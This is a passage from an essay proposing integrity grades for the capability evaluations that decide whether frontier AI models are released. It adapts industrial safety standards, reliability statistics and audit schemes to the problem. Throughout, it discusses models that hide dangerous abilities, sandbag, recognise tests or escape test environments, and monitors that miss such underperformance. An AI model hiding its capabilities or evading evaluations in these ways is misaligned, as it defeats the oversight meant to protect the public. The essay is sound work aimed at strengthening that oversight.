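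The trials also have to resemble real demands. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) says that software test cases must likewise be statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in use, and that nobody knows how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Seeded models are usually older or specially trained, but the next real demand will come from a newer model, which may hide its ability in a way that no seeded model does.

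Finally, the gate has to stay the same while the trials accumulate. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to be confident a repair has not introduced a worse fault is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The invented developer rebuilds its evaluation suite every three years, which leaves time for 18 trials between rebuilds. If the gate misses nothing in all 18, the developer can claim only that the miss rate is below about 15 per cent, and that limit is too high even for SIL 1.

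Industrial plants can pool far more evidence than AI developers can. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) gives an example in which a site observes 750 identical devices for ten years and records 14 dangerous failures in 7,500 device-years, enough to estimate the failure rate directly. An AI developer can't pool evidence this way because it doesn't have 750 copies of its gate facing different dangerous models.

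### What software engineers learned

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify the reliability targets for flight-control software by testing. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the software runs for about 1.1 million years on average before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

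Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and extrapolated how each would improve as programmers removed bugs. Finding just the last bug that kept a program from reaching the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

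A gate's reliability target is far lower. Software testers can often run 598 simulated demands in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli note that even extreme reliability is testable in principle when a system receives few inputs and each test is quick. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test, they calculate an expected test time of 16 days. A gate also receives few inputs, but its tests are slow. If a full trial, including the decision meeting, takes a week, 598 trials run one after another take more than eleven years.

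Later work has qualified the conclusion but not overturned it. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

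Conservative Bayesian methods reduce the number of trials by giving credit for other evidence, such as a careful design process. An assessor states only a limited prior belief, for example being 90 per cent sure that the miss rate is 0.1 per cent or lower. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. All the good gates miss exactly 0.1 per cent, and all the bad ones are only just worse than the target of 0.5 per cent, which makes them hardest to tell apart. After n clean trials, the probability that the gate meets the target is at least

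0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.995ⁿ).

This method reaches 95 per cent confidence after 187 trials instead of 598. If the assessor is only 50 per cent sure at the start, it needs 734 trials. The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior belief. A plant engineer can base such a belief on decades of experience with similar equipment, but nobody has comparable evidence that an AI evaluation misses only one dangerous model in a thousand.

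### A model of detection

Instead of counting trials of the whole gate, we can try to calculate its miss rate from the tests it contains. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place dangerous abilities on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity r(y) at each level y. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If a model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests fail to show that it has crossed is

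exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y* to y.

A model exactly at the threshold will therefore almost certainly get through, and the chance of catching a model grows the further above the threshold it is. So a gate has no single miss rate, because the rate depends on how far above the threshold the models are. The formula also gives another reason to set the trip point below the real limit, because a model at that limit then has to get past all the tests between the two.

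In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, a model that reaches level 10 has an 8 per cent chance of having gone undetected. If the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built harder tests, the chance rises to exp(−0.5 − 0.4), about 41 per cent. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

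All these sensitivities are invented, and Bova and colleagues expect accurate ones to be hard to get. Their model also leaves out false positives and deliberate underperformance. For now, the model is more useful for finding gaps in an evaluation suite than for certifying a miss rate.

### Putting numbers on the harm

Setting a reliability target requires an estimate of harm as well as a miss rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine cyberattack scenarios. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one ransomware scenario, nine experts estimated how these quantities would change as AI solved harder benchmark tasks. A language model simulating experts did the same for all nine scenarios.

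The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. When a model multiplies its inputs, the errors multiply too, so four inputs that are each twice their true value make the result sixteen times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

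Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm, before counting any benefit to defenders. To bring this down to $1 billion, the developer would have to cut harmful exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. Like the required PFD in a layer of protection analysis, that figure specifies how good the safeguards would have to be. But the starting estimate of global cybercrime costs could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are the researchers' assumptions. They rely only on the conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, which holds across the whole range. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

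The Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues proposed for cyber risk in January 2026 make such assumptions easier to inspect. Each node in the network is a variable, such as an attacker's skill, and each arrow shows how one variable changes the probabilities of another. New evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the others. Two nodes, the model's true status and the gate's result, are enough for the earlier calculation that a model cleared by the invented developer's gate has a 4.7 per cent chance of being dangerous. A third node for whether the model hides its ability could influence both channels of the gate, so the network wouldn't have to treat their misses as independent.

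Larger networks need many numbers. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 combinations to fill in, and experts would have to guess most of them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. The models are also hard to validate because there is no set of past AI catastrophes to compare their predictions with.

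### Whether to set a number at all

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to see the results and then decide that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable. The limit also helps the company spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. Murray and colleagues add that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

The argument against letting risk limits determine release decisions is that AI risk estimates are too unreliable. A company that must stay under a limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates, and a figure such as 0.5 per cent can make a guess look like a measurement. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds and to inform release decisions, but not to determine them.

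The objection is right about claims of success, but it is weaker against setting targets, because it can take much less evidence to show that a gate falls short of a target than to show that it meets one. Suppose the hypothetical developer's gate missed two of its first 20 seeded models. A gate with a 0.5 per cent miss rate would miss that many less than one time in 200, so the developer could abandon its claim to that rate within four years.

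With a target, the developer can also see which changes would make it possible to demonstrate the required reliability by testing. The table uses the same limit of one serious harm in a hundred years.

| Demands on the gate | Other layers | Highest tolerable miss rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two a year | None | 0.5% | 598 |
| One every two years | None | 2% | 149 |
| Two a year | Stop nine harms in ten | 5% | 59 |
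| One every two years | Stop nine harms in ten | 20% | 14 |

Safeguards prepared in advance reduce how much testing the gate needs. To count on them, the developer would also need at least 29 trials without a failure to show that they stop nine harms in ten, and some of those trials should use models that the gate has missed. Running 14 trials of the gate and 29 of the safeguards is feasible within a few years, unlike the 598 trials that the gate would otherwise need.

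## What an integrity level for AI evaluations would have to contain

Even if the invented developer completed all 43 of those trials without a failure, its gate would not qualify for a safety integrity level (SIL), because a limit on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is only one part of a SIL. According to the safety-systems firm exida, a safety function must also tolerate faults in its parts, and its makers must have used methods good enough to prevent design errors. A function that reaches SIL 3 on two of these three requirements and SIL 1 on the third is a SIL 1 function. The standards also require the system to be managed throughout its life and assessed by people independent of its builders.

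Engineers have good reasons not to trust a calculated PFD by itself. It usually leaves out systematic failures, and Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, add that analysts may have overlooked some failure modes and that the failure rates they use are uncertain. These problems are worse for a capability gate, because most of its dangerous faults are built in and nobody has failure rates for them.

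| Part of a SIL | Requirement for a capability gate |
|---|---|
| Limit on the PFD | A miss rate measured with seeded models |
| Tolerance of single faults | At least two channels with different weaknesses |
| Proven methods against design error | Documented elicitation and version control |
| Management over the system's life | Retesting after any change to the model or its tools |
| Independent assessment | Assessors with enough access to reach their own conclusion |

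### A miss rate for each kind of model

A grade should rest on a separate miss rate for each kind of seeded model, because an overall rate depends on the mix of kinds. Suppose the invented developer seeds 20 dangerous models that show their ability openly and 5 that hide it, and the gate catches all 20 open models and misses all 5 hidden ones. The overall miss rate is 20 per cent. With 95 open models and 5 hidden ones, the same gate would have an overall miss rate of 5 per cent, although it would still miss every hidden model.

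### Surviving a single fault

Adding a second float switch that can close the valve on its own lets the system tolerate one fault instead of none. The standards limit the SIL that designers can claim for each arrangement, however low its calculated PFD is. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints* that this limit stops designers from using overly optimistic figures to justify designs that are too simple.

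Under IEC 61508, a part counts as simple only if engineers know how it fails, can fully predict its behaviour and have enough field data on it. An evaluation suite meets none of these conditions, so the stricter limits for complex parts would apply. These depend on the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of failures that are either safe or immediately detected:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU).

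Here λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, and λDU is the rate of dangerous failures that they don't detect.

| SFF of a complex part | One channel | Either of two | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | No SIL | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60–90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90–99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

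Suppose the invented developer's suite develops a dangerous fault once in five years and a safe one, such as a crash, once in ten. With no checks running, its SFF is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33 per cent, so the suite alone would not qualify for any SIL. Checks that catch 60 per cent of the dangerous faults would raise the SFF to 73 per cent, enough for SIL 1.

But if the suite crashed once a year instead of once every ten years, its SFF would be 83 per cent even without any checks. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) note this loophole and think it was probably unintended. A scale for AI evaluations should therefore leave out the SFF and require two channels, either of which can trip the gate.

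Deciding whether two channels differ enough takes judgement, but specific questions help. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) extends the standard's checklist from 37 questions to 70. Some of its questions would suit evaluation teams well, such as whether different people designed each channel without communicating.

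Extra channels should earn only limited credit. According to Microchip, a chip maker, two sufficiently independent elements can together count as one level higher than either, but designers may use this rule only once. Otherwise, four SIL 1 elements could add up to SIL 3. Likewise, an AI developer shouldn't be able to keep raising its grade by adding more benchmarks.

### Methods, records and changes

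*Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) explains that even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires a quality system, repeatable and documented development, thorough checking and independent assessment, and that higher levels require more rigour. For an AI evaluation, the basic requirement is a record complete enough for another team to repeat the test. The record should include the exact model version, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and any further training. It should also explain how the testers ruled out refusals and deliberate underperformance as causes of a low score.

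The record should state which kind of assessment the pass depends on. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three common kinds: comparing a new model with one already judged safe, testing for skills that experts consider bottlenecks to serious harm, and simulating large parts of an attack. Comparison with an older model takes little effort, but if the developer wrongly judged that model safe, it will make the same mistake about the new one.

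The developer should retest the model after new training or a change of tools. After a change to a grader or to the software that runs the tests, the developer should also put seeded models through the gate again, because the change may have broken something.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for audit certificates. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model. If a condition changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed the change. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count as material. In the meantime, a developer could list the few changes that need only a quick check, such as a corrected spelling mistake in the model's standing instructions,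 and require a full retest for everything else.

### Independent assessment

Plant engineers distinguish audits from assessments. Nunns writes in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain* that auditors check whether people followed the procedures, while assessors judge whether the arrangements are adequate for safety. A capability gate needs both, because evaluators can follow their plan perfectly and still use a test that can't detect the danger.

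Nunns describes assessments after the initial design, after the detailed design and after factory testing. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* states that the standards require an assessment before the plant introduces the hazard. For a model that might break out of its test environment, that assessment has to come before the first test with tools, rather than before release.

An assessor can accept the system, reject it or give a qualified acceptance, which means the evidence is insufficient and the project team must fix the problem by an agreed date. A developer under pressure to launch could easily treat a qualified acceptance as a pass, so in an AI scheme it should mean the gate has not yet reached the integrity level.

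Under IEC 61508, the required independence rises with the SIL, from a separate person to a separate department to a separate organisation. Omron, a maker of industrial controls, notes that a unit inside the company can count as a separate organisation if it has its own management and resources. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit teams independent enough for frontier AI. Their argument is the better one for releases, because a delayed launch can affect the whole company, including the value of its employees' shares. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and they want to move away from companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

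Assessors also need enough access to disagree with the developer. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, much as the gate trips by default when evidence is missing.

### A draft scale

The illustrative scale below grades the gate for each capability threshold separately, so a developer could have Grade 2 for cybersecurity and Grade 1 for biology. Each grade includes the requirements of the grades below it, and a gate gets the grade of its weakest part.

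| Grade | Evidence required | Decisions that a pass could support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One channel; a written threat model; recorded elicitation and model version; running checks; an expiry date; an assessor from outside the evaluation team | More development and testing under containment; monitored access for a small vetted group |
| 2 | Two channels with different weaknesses, one of which doesn't depend on the model's cooperation; seeded trials that rule out a miss rate above 20%; an outside assessor who can test the model without refusals | General release, if dangerous models rarely reach the gate and other safeguards stop nine harms in ten |
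| 3 | Seeded trials that rule out a miss rate above 5%, using several kinds of hidden ability; an outside organisation that can examine any part of the gate; continuous checks for changes | General release, if dangerous models reach the gate often and other safeguards stop nine harms in ten |
| 4 | Seeded trials that rule out a miss rate above 0.5%; several assessing organisations that work separately | Release with no other protection, including publication of the weights |

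The grade limits only what a developer may do after a model passes the evaluation. Even an ungraded gate should be able to trip, because one sound demonstration of a dangerous ability is enough to trip it. The miss rates come from an invented target of one serious harm in a hundred years, so a different target would change them.

The invented developer's gate misses 8 per cent of dangerous models, well within the limit for Grade 2. But to demonstrate that the gate meets the limit, the developer needs 14 seeded trials without a miss, and the chance of that is only 31 per cent. If the gate misses once, the developer needs 22 trials, but at six a year it can run only 18 between rebuilds of its suite. At eight a year, it could run 24.

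Nobody could reach Grade 4 at present. The table includes it because some developers publish their models' weights, and a developer that does so without other protection depends on its gate as heavily as the fourth row assumes.

### Where published practice would fall

OpenAI's biology tests of Astra, which included a version without refusals and outside testing by SecureBio, illustrate Grade 1 in practice. The public evidence supports Grade 1 at most, because OpenAI could not reliably catch covert underperformance by Astra and no published trial shows how often the whole gate misses a dangerous model.

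Under the draft scale, Grade 1 would not have been enough to justify Astra's general release on the grounds that it was below the Critical threshold for biology. OpenAI did treat Astra as High capability in biology, with the required safeguards, so the gate was not the only protection. The scale is also stricter than anything OpenAI has promised to follow. But it shows how much depended on tests the model could have deliberately failed.

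Anthropic's published practice is strongest on independent assessment, because METR reviewed the company's risk report with access to non-public data. Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first real audits of frontier AI.

Anthropic's exercise with three models trained as saboteurs is the closest published equivalent to a seeded trial, but Grade 2 requires far more than three models. Anthropic's gate therefore also belongs at Grade 1, although it has part of the evidence needed for Grade 2.

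Google's framework describes early-warning tests and alert thresholds but can't show how well the tests work, so it is not enough to place Google on the scale. The same is true of most other developers. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks they studied overall scores from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic). Seven scored zero for internal audit. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

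The study also suggests that companies could improve without inventing new practices. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

### What existing schemes grade

The closest existing proposal is from Brundage and colleagues, who define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. The costs are their own rough estimates.

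| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; mainly the ability to query the model, with some private information | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's internals | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
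| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to every model and decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal, published in January 2026, describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. It recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

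An AAL grades how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favorable or not, so an AAL-2 audit could find that a company's gate is terrible. The scheme does not require a miss rate or a second evaluation channel, so it couldn't replace the draft scale, but an auditor could use both. For example, an AAL-2 auditor could reproduce some of a developer's evaluations, look for sandbagging and confirm that the gate deserves Grade 2.

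Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. They grade how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product against a stated set of security claims, not how secure the product is, and two products with the same level may protect against different threats. If an AI scale worked the same way, a developer could earn a high grade by testing thoroughly for the wrong danger, so the assessor should also judge the threat model. Under Common Criteria, independent laboratories test the products but national bodies award the certificates, and this separation is worth copying.

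The aviation software standard DO-178C has five levels, based on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. Level A, for failures that could be catastrophic, requires developers to meet 71 objectives, while Level D requires 26 and Level E none. The levels grade the rigour of the work and don't assign a failure rate to the software.

DO-178C assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do and check the code against it. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a frontier model can do. But the developer can specify the gate, including the decision rule and the software that runs the tests, so aviation methods could suit those parts well.

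ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. A gate with an AI grader resembles the first case. ISO/IEC lists obstacles to checking AI systems, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage, and drift over time.

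A set of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to follow. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The comment period for a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026. Road vehicles have their own specification on AI and safety, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024). All this work concerns AI in or around machines that need to operate safely, and none of it grades the tests used to decide whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release.

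### A grade without failure statistics

Safety integrity levels (SILs) originally made most sense for hardware with a known record of failures, and AI evaluations have no such record. Even for ordinary software, testing usually can't show that a system has met its SIL, so Redmill treats the SIL as a target that determines how rigorous the work has to be.

One reply is to grade the process and make no claim about probability. A 1994 guideline from the British motor industry did this for vehicle software. Its five integrity levels depend on how difficult the vehicle would be to control if the system failed. It used terms such as "extremely improbable" instead of numbers because very low failure rates could not be measured. A process-only version of the draft scale would drop the miss rates and keep the other requirements.

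But a process grade can encourage the bad argument that a system has the required safety integrity level (SIL) because the team followed the process for that SIL. Redmill takes this argument from Hamilton and Rees. Lindsay and McDermid, whom Redmill also cites, say assessors need criteria for how thoroughly developers have checked the product itself.

The best compromise is to publish a process grade and the seeded trial results side by side, without combining them. A developer might report a Grade 2 process and one miss in 14 dangerous seeded models. That result would not rule out a miss rate above 20 per cent, but readers would know that the developer had done the work Grade 2 requires and that the gate had missed a model. For the next few years, this would be more useful than the miss-rate requirements in the draft scale, because few developers could complete enough trials to meet them.

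### New models that may adapt to the test

Redmill warns that a system with a given SIL in one application may not be safe in another that requires the same SIL, because even a trivial difference between the applications can matter. Every new model is a new application for a capability gate. OpenAI's monitor was far worse at catching deliberate underperformance by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol, so a grade based on the older model would have been badly misleading for the newer one.

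A developer can partly address this by treating the gate's grade as provisional for each new generation of models until the gate has caught seeded models built from that generation. This testing takes time, and until it is done the developer would have to restrict the new model as if the gate had a lower grade.

The possibility that a model will adapt to the test is harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments that the audited company can't observe, so that it can't train its models for the test. This doesn't prevent a model from recognising an unfamiliar test by itself.

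Redmill describes a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, that limits how low a failure rate anyone can claim for a function at each SIL, however reliable they think the function is. An AI scheme could similarly cap a gate at Grade 1 if the developer tells a model to hide its ability and can't reliably detect or undo the underperformance. Even a gate that passed this check might miss a model that hid its ability in some other way, and I don't know of a full answer to this objection.

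### Unearned trust

People may also read too much into a grade. Redmill complains about suppliers who describe a product as "a SIL 3 pump", although safety depends on how and where a plant uses it. An AI developer could similarly advertise a "Grade 2 model", even though the grade applies to the gate. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues report that the public persistently believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors' actual job is more modest. They also cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

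Developers already tell the public that they have tested their models for dangerous capabilities, which can mean anything from a quick multiple-choice test to months of work by specialists. A grade would distinguish between these, although some people would still trust it too much. To limit that risk, the body that awards the grade should be able to withdraw it, and developers should have to publish it with its conditions. The invented developer's statement might read: "Grade 2 process for the biological threshold, for this model version, until 30 June. The gate missed one of 14 dangerous seeded models. This grade does not support publishing the weights."
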